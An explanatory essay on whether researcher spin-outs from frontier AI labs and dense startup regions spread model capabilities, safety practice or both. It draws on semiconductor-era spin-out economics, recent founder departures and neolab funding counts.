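# Do startup clusters and researcher spin-outs spread AI capabilities, safety practice, or both?

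## What spin-outs, clusters and diffusion mean

A spin-out is a new firm whose founders left an existing firm to start it, whether or not the old firm took part. Researchers who left frontier labs (companies that train AI models at or near the best current level of general capability) founded a number of today's AI companies, mostly in a few regions that already had many technology firms. The founders take some of the old lab's knowledge with them. Some of that knowledge makes models more capable, and some helps a developer find and limit the harm its models could do. Whether both kinds spread when people leave, or mainly the first, affects how much risk each additional developer brings. Spin-outs are much older than AI, and the best-known case is in the semiconductor industry.

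### Fairchild Semiconductor

William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, opened a laboratory in Mountain View, California, in 1956. He was hard to work for, and the next year eight of his leading employees left together and started Fairchild Semiconductor. The industrialist Sherman Fairchild provided the money, and his company had an option to buy the new firm, which it used in 1959. Sales had passed $20 million by 1960, according to the Computer History Museum. Much of the firm's later influence came from the planar process, which made transistor manufacturing less like a handcraft and more like printing. One of the eight, Jean Hoerni, had described the process on two pages of his patent notebook.

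Fairchild's own staff then began leaving to start firms. The first was Rheem Semiconductor in 1959, and four of Fairchild's eight founders started Amelco in 1961. *Fairchildren*, the Computer History Museum's catalogue of these firms, records that general manager Charles Sporck left in 1967 to rebuild National Semiconductor in Santa Clara, Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968, and eight more Fairchild staff founded AMD in 1969. Moore and Noyce recruited many Fairchild scientists and managers, including Andrew Grove, a future chief executive of Intel. Fairchild was thus both a spin-out of Shockley's laboratory and the parent of Intel, a parent being the firm that the founders left. Fairchild never fully recovered from the departures. Many of its spin-outs failed too, but the museum notes that their staff quickly found new jobs nearby, so even a failed firm could pass on what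 its people had learned.

The number of companies that came out of Fairchild depends on how they are counted. A genealogy chart printed in 1986 traced 126 semiconductor companies directly to Fairchild. *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (Klepper, 2009) credits it with 24 of the 91 spin-outs in its data. Klepper used a narrower set of firms and assigned each spin-out to the company where its main founder had last worked in the industry. If the founder had worked at Fairchild only earlier in his career, the spin-out was assigned to another company. Anyone who counts the companies that "came out of" an AI lab has to make the same choice, which can change the total several-fold.

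The place changed too. The area around Silicon Valley had no transistor producers before 1955. By 1975 it had five of the ten largest semiconductor firms and 43% of the industry's output. A region like this, where many firms, workers and investors of one industry sit close together, is a cluster. Klepper's explanation for it is heredity. In his model a firm has either high or low competence, and a spin-out can have high competence only if its parent had it, and even then only with probability p<sub>s</sub>. Would-be firms enter if they expect to at least break even, which they do with probability Π<sub>H</sub> + ½ if they are highly competent and Π<sub>L</sub> + ½ if they are not, where Π stands for typical profit and Π<sub>H</sub> is the larger. Someone who leaves a strong firm with a plan for a new one therefore goes through with it with probability

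p<sub>s</sub>(Π<sub>H</sub> + ½) + (1 − p<sub>s</sub>)(Π<sub>L</sub> + ½),

against Π<sub>L</sub> + ½ for someone who leaves a weak firm. Strong firms end up with more offspring, and better ones. Since founders tend to stay where they already live and work, one exceptional firm can fill a region. The records fit: of the firms whose origins Klepper could trace, 53 of the 56 in Silicon Valley were spin-outs, against 15 of 36 elsewhere. *Heredity* is not the whole story for everyone, however. *The Coevolution of Technologies and Institutions* (2006) puts more weight on the electronics industry that the region had before Fairchild arrived. For AI the disagreement comes down to whether to watch the best labs' leavers or the regions they settle in.

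### What can leave a lab

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge, practices or finished products from the organisation that first had them to others. Job changes are one channel among several. Transistor technology, for example, spread by licence before Fairchild existed. AT&T, whose scientists invented the transistor, was under antitrust pressure and shared its patents and know-how liberally. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, uses the word more narrowly, for the spread of artefacts such as trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights. It covers open publication, replication, incremental research and independent discovery, but leaves out leaks by lab staff, which did not seem to have mattered up to then. It does not include job changes among its mechanisms. A study of spin-outs needs a wider definition that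 distinguishes what people know from what they have written down and what they have built.

Codified knowledge is knowledge in papers, code or documents, and it can spread without its authors. For example, anyone could read OpenAI's May 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3. Still, 23 months passed before Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3 that Rethink Priorities found.

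One reason for such delays is that papers leave things out. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that tries to reconstruct the code behind machine-learning papers. It sorts the missing knowledge using a scheme from the sociologist Harry Collins. Relational knowledge is what authors skip because they assume the reader knows the earlier work. Somatic knowledge comes from practice, such as telling from a training log whether an implementation is correct. Collective knowledge is the tricks and conventions that a research community shares, which any single member may struggle to state. In the study's formal definition, a decision is tacit if an agent cannot settle it from a paper alone but can with related papers' code, the results of trial runs and the wider community's implementations. On 40 recent papers, the system's reconstructions performed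 on average 10.04% worse than the official code.

Much of what papers omit can be recovered from other public material. But the definition partly guarantees this result, because it excludes know-how that no public code or log reveals. If a lab publishes neither code nor logs, the excluded know-how may be the main reason to hire someone who worked there.

Tacit knowledge in the ordinary sense includes the rest. Michael Polanyi's classic statement of the idea is that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026) quotes it and gives workplace examples: the reasons behind a design, the memory of past failures, and rules of thumb that nobody wrote down.

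In AI, the judgement needed to diagnose a failing training run is a good example. While a model trains, engineers watch its loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts the training text. The loss should fall fairly smoothly, but sometimes it spikes. The team behind the open model K2-V2 had a numerical threshold for what counts as a spike, but *K2-V2* (2025) explains that they rolled the run back to an earlier state only when a spike was wide and "malignant". A newcomer can copy the threshold more easily than the ability to decide that a spike is malignant while expensive chips are held up. Many standard remedies also steady a run without necessarily identifying what went wrong, a gap that *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) sets out to fill.

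Sometimes the curve gives no such warning. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which hosts and trains open models, restarted the training of a small model after 1 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read). A reader's summary, *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), attributes the problem to the processors that shared the work starting from the same random seed, when each needed its own. The playbook criticizes published reports for usually omitting such episodes. By writing this one up, Hugging Face turned it into codified knowledge. The boundary of what is codified therefore moves, and a trick learned through difficult experience can appear in a manual a year later.

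Some tacit knowledge is held by a group rather than by any one member. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists' sense of which papers to take seriously forms in conversation within small, closed circles of experts. If knowledge of how to train large models is at all like that, a team that leaves together, as the eight who left Shockley Semiconductor did, takes much more of it than one person leaving alone.

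Artefacts are finished things that work without their makers. The most important kind is a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) accompanies six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and the weights of the largest are a 758-gigabyte download. The team also released 380 intermediate checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the training logs and 17 code repositories. Code is a borderline case, since a person can either study it to learn a method or just run it. Anyone who downloads the weights and has a server with enough AI chips gets the model's abilities at once, and needs to understand very little about how it was made. People can't learn to train the next model from the weights alone, although the logs and checkpoints may help.

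An employer can lock up its weights and hold back its papers. What a researcher has learned to notice goes home every evening.

### Capability and safety practice

A capability is something a model can do, such as write working software. Capabilities spread between labs when more developers can build or obtain models with those abilities. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm, such as help with weapons, advanced cyberattack or autonomous AI research. The know-how behind it is often quite general, because an engineer who can fix a failing training run can do so whatever the finished model is good at.

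Safety practice has four parts, and they do not leave a lab with equal ease.

Techniques include training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and filtering its answers. A lab can publish them, and a new firm can copy them from the paper, though usually not perfectly.

Routines are things a lab does repeatedly, such as testing each new model for dangerous capabilities before release and having someone outside the product team read the results. A founder who saw only the final report may not know how to run the tests.

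Written rules include the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model abilities trigger which tests and safeguards. Such rules are the easiest part of safety practice to copy, but a copied document is little evidence of what the firm does.

Norms are what colleagues expect of one another, for example that a researcher who asks to delay a launch will be listened to and won't be punished for it later. They are close to Collins's collective knowledge. A founder can describe them to new staff, but the new staff have to come to believe them.

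Capability and safety practice overlap. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network is a safety practice, but it also gives the developer a way to measure progress at breaking in. A single paper can also spread both kinds of knowledge. *K2-Horizon*, for example, includes training recipes and a chapter on safety evaluation.

### Three tests of diffusion

Saying that knowledge spread to a new firm can mean that somebody there has it, that the firm has decided to use it, or that the firm has the compute and staff to act on it. All three were true of Intel. Moore and Noyce brought their experience with them, committed the company to a particular process for making memory chips, and had investors' money and many former Fairchild colleagues to carry it out.

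The main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 differed between organisations. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google's AI labs already had the engineers, data and computing power, but lacked the insight that such models would be so useful. Most others lacked the ability to act, mainly because of limited access to compute and secondly because of limited expertise. Compute and expertise can partly substitute for each other. With about $2 million to spend on compute, replicating GPT-3 would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With about $10 million, a developer could afford more failed attempts and would have needed only some four people with two years' experience of large models between them. These are rough estimates for an outdated generation of models, and the dollar figures don't apply to a frontier lab today, though the trade-off probably does.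 The companion piece, *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, lists four inputs to AI development: compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent. A departing researcher brings talent and some of the insights, but somebody else has to pay for the compute.

A firm can put capability knowledge into practice without doing the same for safety. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, a large open model from Meta, but a team that small cannot also staff serious testing. Suppose one of them helped write the old lab's safety framework and now publishes a similar one. The knowledge has reached the new firm, and the firm has adopted it, at least on paper. If nobody has time to run the tests the framework requires, the firm has not put it into practice.

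Financial incentives also favor adopting capabilities over safety practice. Customers pay a developer for what its model can do for them, but if the model helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers, most of the victims will never have been its customers. The developer therefore bears the full cost of safety testing and collects only part of the benefit, a standard externality problem. Developers still have some financial reason to invest in safety, because business customers pay for a model that won't leak their files, and courts and regulators can make a firm pay for some of the harm it causes. This incentive is weakest for rare and very large harms, which customers don't consider when choosing a model and which a young company could not pay for anyway.

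Klepper's model is useful here, although he built it for other purposes. He assumes that a spin-out is more likely than average to have a trait if its parent had it, and less likely if its parent did not. This inheritance applies equally to capability and safety, so a careful parent should have careful spin-outs. But firms in the model enter only if they expect to at least break even, and they close when profits fall below zero. Traits that raise profits therefore spread both by inheritance and by helping firms enter and survive, while traits that cost money spread only by inheritance. A safety routine could pass intact from a lab to its spin-outs and still become rarer over the following years, as the firms that kept it lost ground to those that did not.

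## Why researchers leave frontier labs to found new firms

Researchers' motives for leaving a lab affect which knowledge and habits their new firms start with. A researcher who leaves because she thinks the lab is making a mistake will probably build something different from what the lab builds, while one who leaves because she has learned profitable skills there will probably build something similar. Economists have studied why people found spin-outs in the car, laser, semiconductor and disk drive industries, and their explanations fall roughly under heredity, disagreement and learning.

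### Heredity

Klepper's idea that strong firms have more and better spin-outs has held up fairly well outside Silicon Valley. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) gathers the results of earlier studies. In cars, tires, semiconductors, disk drives and lasers, firms that performed better, for example by lasting longer or reaching a larger market share, had more spin-outs. The spin-outs of better firms also performed better in each of these industries except lasers, and the same was true of law firms.

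Some of this could reflect size, because a big firm has more people who might leave. In disk drives, though, firms with better technology had more spin-outs even after researchers adjusted for size. But in *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance*, Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues (2004) used data from 1977 to 1997 and found that disk-drive firms strong in both technology and pioneering new markets had fewer spin-outs than firms strong in only one. A firm with both strengths can presumably turn more of its employees' ideas into products, so they have less reason to leave.

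For AI, the heredity theory predicts that the founders of most new labs, and of the best new labs, will come from the best existing labs. It does not explain why a well-paid employee of a successful firm would want to leave.

### Disagreement

In *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit*, Klepper (2007) explains the concentration of American car making with a theory in which disagreements lead employees to start rival firms. He tests the theory on every company that entered the industry between 1895 and 1966. He and Thompson also examined the leading spin-outs one by one.

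Olds Motor Works is typical. Ransom Olds had given control of the company to Samuel Smith, a wealthy businessman, to pay for its entry into cars. The two clashed over whether to build larger cars and whether to spend money on reducing defects. Smith's side won, and Olds left in 1904 to found Reo. Two years later the head of sales and the chief engineer proposed a new four-cylinder car. The Smiths withdrew their support at the last minute, so the two men left and built it with another car maker's money. Eight of the nine leading car spin-outs that Klepper and Thompson list began with some kind of dispute. Similarly, some of Fairchild's founders left to start Amelco after Gordon Moore, then head of research, failed to see the full potential of integrated circuits.

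Such quarrels are hard to explain, because rational people who share the same aims and tell each other what they know should end up with the same opinion. Klepper and Thompson (2005), in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, called the modelling "rather challenging" for this reason. In their later model, like-minded people start a firm and then receive different evidence about the best strategy over time. Talking about it brings their views closer together, but some managers have trouble judging an employee's idea and give it too little weight. The employee leaves if people outside the firm can judge the idea better and it is good enough to justify the cost of a new firm.

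For example, suppose a lab's managers and one of its researchers both give a new training method a 50% chance of working. The researcher runs an experiment that ought to raise this to 70%. The managers can't tell how careful the experiment was, so they raise their estimate only to 55%. If the method is worth funding at 60% or more, they will turn it down, and the researcher has a reason to look for investors.

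If this account is right, the people who leave should be senior enough to have had a say in decisions, and their new firms should pursue what the parent rejected. Departures should also cluster around changes in ownership or leadership, as they did in several industries. Spin-outs were more common when a company from another industry bought the parent and, among semiconductor firms, when the parent hired a chief executive from outside. In cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms, the rate also rose until the parent was about 14 years old, then fell. The rejected idea need not be new. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that many founders left to continue with an old technology that their employer was abandoning.

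The case histories rely partly on the founders' own accounts, which is a weakness because founders whose companies did well have an incentive to remember their former bosses as unwilling to listen.

### Learning on the job

In Franco and Filson's (2000) model in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, which does not include quarrels, everyone has some level of know-how, θ. In each period, a person works outside the industry, works as a researcher for a firm inside it, or runs a firm. If a researcher's employer has more know-how than she does, she learns the employer's know-how with probability λ and can use it in her own firm from the next period.

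Because the chance to learn is valuable, researchers accept lower pay to get it. Let W<sub>0</sub> be the wage outside the industry and w the researcher's wage inside it. Let θ<sub>r</sub> be her own know-how and θ<sub>f</sub> the firm's. V(θ) is the value of all her future earnings if she has know-how θ, and β is the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. In equilibrium

W<sub>0</sub> − w = βλ[V(θ<sub>f</sub>) − V(θ<sub>r</sub>)].

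The left side is the pay she gives up, and the right side is her expected gain from learning. Suppose that she has a 10% chance of picking up the firm's know-how within a year, that the know-how would add $10 million to her future earnings, and that β is 0.9. She would work for $900,000 a year less than she could earn elsewhere.

The model predicts that the most advanced firms pay a researcher of given skill the least, that these firms are the ones that produce spin-outs, and that a spin-out's survival depends on its parent's know-how. Franco and Filson compared the model with the disk-drive industry, where spin-outs were the most important type of new firm between 1977 and 1997. Six of the seven descendants of one company, Shugart, were still operating in 1991, including the four largest firms in the American market for drives sold to computer makers. But Klepper and Thompson note that in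 later work by Franco and Filson, contrary to the model's prediction, spin-outs from parents with better technology did not last longer, and if anything lasted less long.

In this model, employees pay for what they learn, so the market outcome is efficient, and society is better off the more easily people can imitate their employers. But the model doesn't count harm to bystanders, so this conclusion may not apply to dangerous products.

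### The AI family tree

Former Google researchers founded many current AI companies. In 2017 eight people at Google published the paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. By 2023 all eight had left, and seven of them had co-founded companies. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Noam Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI after Google declined to release a chatbot that he and Daniel De Freitas had built. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar helped found Adept and then Essential AI, Jakob Uszkoreit co-founded the biotechnology firm Inceptive, and Illia Polosukhin co-founded NEAR, which turned from AI to blockchains. Llion Jones, who complained that bureaucracy kept him from getting anything done at Google, co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. The eighth, Łukasz Kaiser, went to OpenAI.

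OpenAI then produced its own spin-out when Dario and Daniela Amodei left with five other researchers and founded Anthropic in 2021. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, says they were convinced that larger models would keep improving and were outspoken about safety. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

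Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, supported removing its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Altman returned, and Sutskever resigned over the company's commercial direction, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent*. In June 2024 he launched Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left that September, saying she wanted time to explore on her own. Verdict calls her exit amicable but adds that its timing raised questions about OpenAI's reorganisation. She founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her.

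Some researchers leave because they want to publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind in 2023 to found Mistral in Paris with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. They wanted to release open models at a time when OpenAI and Google kept their best models closed. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind to start Reflection in 2024, which has also adopted an open-weight strategy.

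David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, left the lab for Ineffable Intelligence in January 2026. He wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that four of the six people who later joined him as ‘cofounders’ were former DeepMind colleagues. Three of those four had worked with him on AlphaStar, a system that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

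Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 because he thought that language models, which Meta and its rivals had focused on, would reach a dead end. His company, AMI Labs, aims to build systems that can plan ahead. DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn* reports that AMI Labs raised more than $1 billion when it was a month old and had 12 employees. Many of LeCun's collaborators at AMI Labs had worked with him at Meta.

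Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025, after about a year, to found Mirendil, which is building AI that does the work of an AI researcher and plans to sell that ability to everyone outside the large labs. The large labs develop such systems for their own use and forbid customers to use their models to build them, according to Dina (2026), in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*.

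Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, was probably the most senior researcher to leave. After 27 years at Google, he left in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals to found Discovery Loop, a company to automate experiments, starting with machine learning. The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026) quotes Dean as saying that they had been working on different things but "were all starting to see the possibility" of automating science and engineering. The founders did not describe a quarrel, and Google became a founding investor and supplies the cloud computing. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced that the company had 43 people and $1.2 billion by December. He also claimed that his staff were at least ten times as productive as what the team had seen elsewhere, but gave only "various metrics" as support.

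According to the newsletter The AI Corner, a slide in Discovery Loop's investor pitch lists AI founders who once worked on its team's projects at Google, including founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, SSI, Thinking Machines and Mistral. Klepper classified spin-outs by the founder's last employer, so he would still count Anthropic as a spin-out of OpenAI and Mirendil as a spin-out of Anthropic. But Neyshabur, a founder of Mirendil, had spent more than five years at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and only about one at Anthropic, so most of what he knew probably didn't come from Anthropic.

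### How well the accounts fit AI

Disagreement explains more cases than any other reason. Shazeer, Amodei, Sutskever and LeCun were all senior people who started companies to do something their employers would not do, or would not do enough of. Silver's case is closer to the one Thompson and Chen describe. Learning from experience made DeepMind famous in its early years, and he is developing the idea further while the large labs put most of their effort into language models.

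Investors gave a similar explanation to CNBC, whose article in.gr summarises in *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026). A partner at the venture firm HV Capital said that commercial pressure leaves researchers at the big labs less freedom to work on anything except language models. A managing director at Eurazeo, which backed AMI Labs, said that founders from leading labs know both what works at large scale and what those labs are neglecting. The explanation is plausible, though both investors have an interest in it because they make their living by funding people who leave.

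Discovery Loop doesn't fit, at least on the public evidence. Google's stake suggests an older theory, which Klepper and Thompson also discuss, in which the firm knows about an idea but the idea is worth more outside it. The departure came on the same day Google announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive, but this timing is weak evidence of why the four founders left, because they had shown their slides to investors some weeks earlier.

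The evidence for heredity is mixed. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 founders of new labs who came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs in its comparison combined. The count isn't adjusted for how many people each lab employs, and DeepMind is older than OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind also isn't clearly the best parent firm at the moment, since Kahn reports a perception that it is struggling. The disk-drive result of Agarwal and colleagues may help explain its lead. Google was strong in research but slow to turn it into a chatbot, while OpenAI and Anthropic have been good at both research and selling. If AI resembles disk drives, Google should therefore produce more spin-outs. This explanation is tentative because it rests on one industry and four labs.

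Leading labs don't pay less, but this doesn't show that Franco and Filson's wage prediction is wrong, because their model predicts a discount only for people who still have something to learn. If θ<sub>r</sub> equals θ<sub>f</sub>, the right side of the equation is zero, so the predicted discount is too. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report that established companies offer experienced researchers cash packages that the new labs can't match for many employees, and that Meta's offers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Meta might pay so much partly to acquire rivals' know-how by hiring their staff, but existing firms can't do this in the model, which also treats all researchers as equally productive. A fairer test would compare what leading and lesser labs pay equally able beginners.

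Founders can now raise money so easily that a mild disagreement is enough to make leaving worthwhile, and none of the three accounts gives this enough weight. In the disagreement model, outsiders fund a spin-out because they can judge its idea better than the parent's managers could. AI investors often seem to judge the people instead. A report on these deals by Leonis Capital, another venture firm, compares pricing a new lab to an auction of departing talent, in which the price depends on who the founders are, who agrees to join them and how keen other investors already are. A Chinese version of the report appears in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Some investors approach researchers before any quarrel. Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture firm Flying Fish, approached Silver in early 2024, almost two years before he left DeepMind, to prepare in case he started a company. Flying Fish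 became his first investor, and Gorham later joined him.

Easy access to funding also makes it hard to test how a lab's age affects spin-outs. OpenAI was about nine years old when Sutskever and Murati left, and DeepMind was about 15 when Silver did, both near the ages at which spin-outs peaked in other industries. But Anthropic was only four when Mirendil's founders left. The investment boom reached all three labs at the same time, and it may matter more than their age.

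### How many new labs there are

Investors and the press call the recent companies neolabs, research-led AI firms that usually have founders from frontier labs. Published counts differ by a factor of four. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a report by *The Economist* that counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion in combined funding. Fewer than 35% of them, or at most ten, had a commercial product. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years, and Leonis Capital counts 119 companies and $94.3 billion since 2024.

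The counts differ partly because they cover different periods, and probably more because they use different definitions. Leonis includes robotics and AI for science as well as companies that train general-purpose models. Radical also benefits if the category looks large, because it owns stakes in several of the companies, including World Labs and Periodic Labs, and it ends its article by inviting neolab founders to get in touch. *The Economist* has no such stake, so its figure is the safest of the three for a narrow definition.

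The average amount raised per company is similar in all three counts, between about $0.8 billion and $1 billion. But it is a poor guide to what a typical neolab has raised, because SSI alone has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia in July 2026. If *The Economist*'s total includes all of SSI's funding, SSI accounts for more than a third of that total, with around 50 employees.

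Figures for all AI startups are a poor substitute. According to CNBC, the data firm Dealroom found that in roughly the first four months of 2026, investors put $18.8 billion into AI startups founded since the beginning of 2025. Most of those startups have no plan to train a frontier model.

### Going back

Many founders later leave the firms they started. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, but its co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz of the founding team, and another researcher, Lia Guy, was reportedly following them. SSI lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta in June 2025, after Meta tried and failed to buy the company. At H Company, a French startup founded by former DeepMind staff, three of the five co-founders have left. They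 cited "operational differences", and Verdict adds that investors may have had too much control.

A former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. A young lab's shares may one day be worth billions, but staff can turn Google or Meta shares into cash within months. Kahn and Goldman also suggest that the new labs may not get enough AI chips for the research they want to do, and that some staff used to frequent releases may dislike working for a company with few products. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went back to the part of OpenAI that runs its products, which fits the last explanation.

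Sometimes a large company hires most of a startup's team at once, with or without buying the startup, in a deal known as an acquihire. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of their colleagues from Inflection, a chatbot developer, and paid to license its models. Amazon made a similar deal that June to hire Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and part of his team. In August Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas, who had left because of its caution, along with some of Character.AI's researchers, and licensed the company's technology. All three startups continued to operate, but they lost most of the people who had made them serious developers of models.

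Radical Ventures considers an exit of this kind, or a sale to a large software company, the usual outcome for a neolab. It expects most neolabs never to reach the frontier. It also warns that the number of possible buyers is shrinking and that regulators are looking harder at acquihires, so more neolabs may run out of money.

### Foundings and independent developers

The number of independent frontier developers is therefore growing much more slowly than the number of new firms. Of the spin-outs described above, only Anthropic has clearly reached the frontier. Cohere and Mistral have trained their own models for years without joining the leaders. Other founders may never try to reach the frontier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* that Discovery Loop will rely mostly on other companies' frontier models, at least at first. It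 also estimates when each of six well-funded neolabs will first have its own frontier model.

| Company | Founder's last lab | Raised | Median forecast | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | about $8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection | Google DeepMind | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | over $2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
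| Ineffable Intelligence | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | Google DeepMind | $1.2 billion | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | Meta | about $1 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

These forecasts are one company's guesses, and the ranges are so wide that the exact medians mean little. For labs that release their models, FutureSearch defines a frontier model as one in the top five of a recognised index. A newcomer can therefore enter only by displacing another model, so the forecasts can't show whether the frontier is getting more crowded. The definition also puts AMI Labs and Ineffable at a disadvantage, because their methods might succeed without showing up in a ranking of language models.

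Independence is also a matter of degree. Google has invested in Ineffable and Discovery Loop and provides computing power to both. Reflection rents its computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. Companies like these can choose their own research, but a supplier or part-owner could do a lot to stop them from carrying it out.

An acquihire removes an independent developer but doesn't reverse the spread of knowledge, because staff often end up at a different company from the one where they started. Suleyman, for example, co-founded DeepMind and later worked at Google. Microsoft, which had until then relied mainly on OpenAI's models, acquihired him and most of his team from Inflection. In August 2025 it released a large language model that his new division had trained.

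## How dense startup regions lower the cost of entry

Entry cost is the money, time and scarce inputs that a new firm needs before it can compete. Economists since Alfred Marshall have argued that it is lower in a cluster because firms there can share workers, suppliers and ideas. But an industry can cluster without these savings. In Klepper's account, Silicon Valley filled up with chip makers because good firms produced good spin-outs, whose founders stayed near home. So the large number of AI companies in the San Francisco Bay Area doesn't by itself show that new labs face lower entry costs there.

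### Where the companies and the money are

California companies raised $366 billion in venture capital between January and August 2026, about 13 times as much as companies in second-placed New York, according to PitchBook data in the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax or not, California still dominates venture funding* (2026). The newspaper reports that California received around 90% of the national total, but also that it raised three times as much as all other states combined, which would make its share about 75%. Half of the $366 billion went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Without those two companies, California's share would be between 60% and 82%, depending on which figure is right.

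Most of this money goes to one part of the state. From April to June 2026, companies in Silicon Valley raised $98 billion and companies in the New York area $11.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire exodus?* (2026). Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in those months, but even without it, Silicon Valley raised almost three times as much as New York. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *舊金山AI熱潮持續延燒* (2026) reports that about 80% of American venture investment in AI between 2020 and early 2026 went to the Bay Area, and that the startup accelerator Y Combinator counted 881 AI startups headquartered in San Francisco.

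AI jobs are much more spread out than investment. Muro and Methkupally (2025) found in a Brookings Institution study, *Mapping the AI economy*, that the Bay Area had 13% of AI-related job postings. The top 30 of the study's 387 metropolitan areas together had 67%, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Fort Worth Metro Named ‘AI Star Hub’ in Brookings Report*. The gap between 80% of the money and 13% of the postings probably arises because a bank or hospital anywhere in the country may advertise for AI skills, while a few labs take most of the investment. For the founder of a new lab, a more useful number would be the Bay Area's share of people who have trained large models, which is probably closer to 80% than to 13%.

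These are all shares of American totals, so they don't show how the Bay Area compares with London, Paris or Beijing. DeepMind is based in London and Mistral in Paris, so founders can start labs elsewhere.

### What a newcomer gets from its neighbours

The most obvious advantage is a pool of specialists who can change jobs without moving house. A researcher who leaves a San Francisco lab for a startup across town keeps her home and her children's school, and her partner keeps his job, so the startup doesn't have to pay her to relocate. It can also recruit from several labs at once. Humans&, a startup that wants to build AI for communication and collaboration, recruited its founding team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other institutions, CNA reported in January 2026.

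Investors who already know the founders, often as former colleagues, can decide faster and with less evidence, though they may still not know whether the idea will work. Angela Jiang, an early product manager at OpenAI, started Worktrace AI, which watches people work in order to automate business tasks. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, her investors include OpenAI's strategy chief, its head of ChatGPT, and Mira Murati. At Humans&, co-founder Georges Harik, Google's seventh employee, helped lead the investment round.

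A new firm can buy from shared suppliers what it would otherwise have to make. For example, law firms that set up startups every week have standard contracts ready and know what investors will accept.

A cluster also reduces what people lose if their startup fails. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and thinks a startup has a 70% chance of failing. If she would then need six months to find a similar job, her expected loss from unemployment is 0.7 × $500,000, or $350,000. If a nearby lab would hire her within a month, it is about $58,000. The startup can therefore attract her with less pay or fewer shares. Three members of Thinking Machines' founding team were able to go straight back to OpenAI, which fits this account, although their company had not failed. Nearby labs that would hire people after a startup fails will also hire them before it does, so a new lab in a dense region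 both recruits and loses staff more easily.

People from different firms also meet by chance and may learn something useful. In the early semiconductor industry, they met after work in bars such as the Wagon Wheel. Economists have measured this channel more directly than the other channels, although it is the hardest to observe.

### Silicon Valley and Route 128

*Inside-Out* (Saxenian, 1996), the classic evidence that a region can help new firms, compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology belt around Boston. Both grew out of military spending and university research, and they had roughly the same number of technology jobs in 1975. Over the next 15 years, Silicon Valley added about 150,000 more, three times as many as Route 128, even though land, offices and staff cost more there and taxes were about the same.

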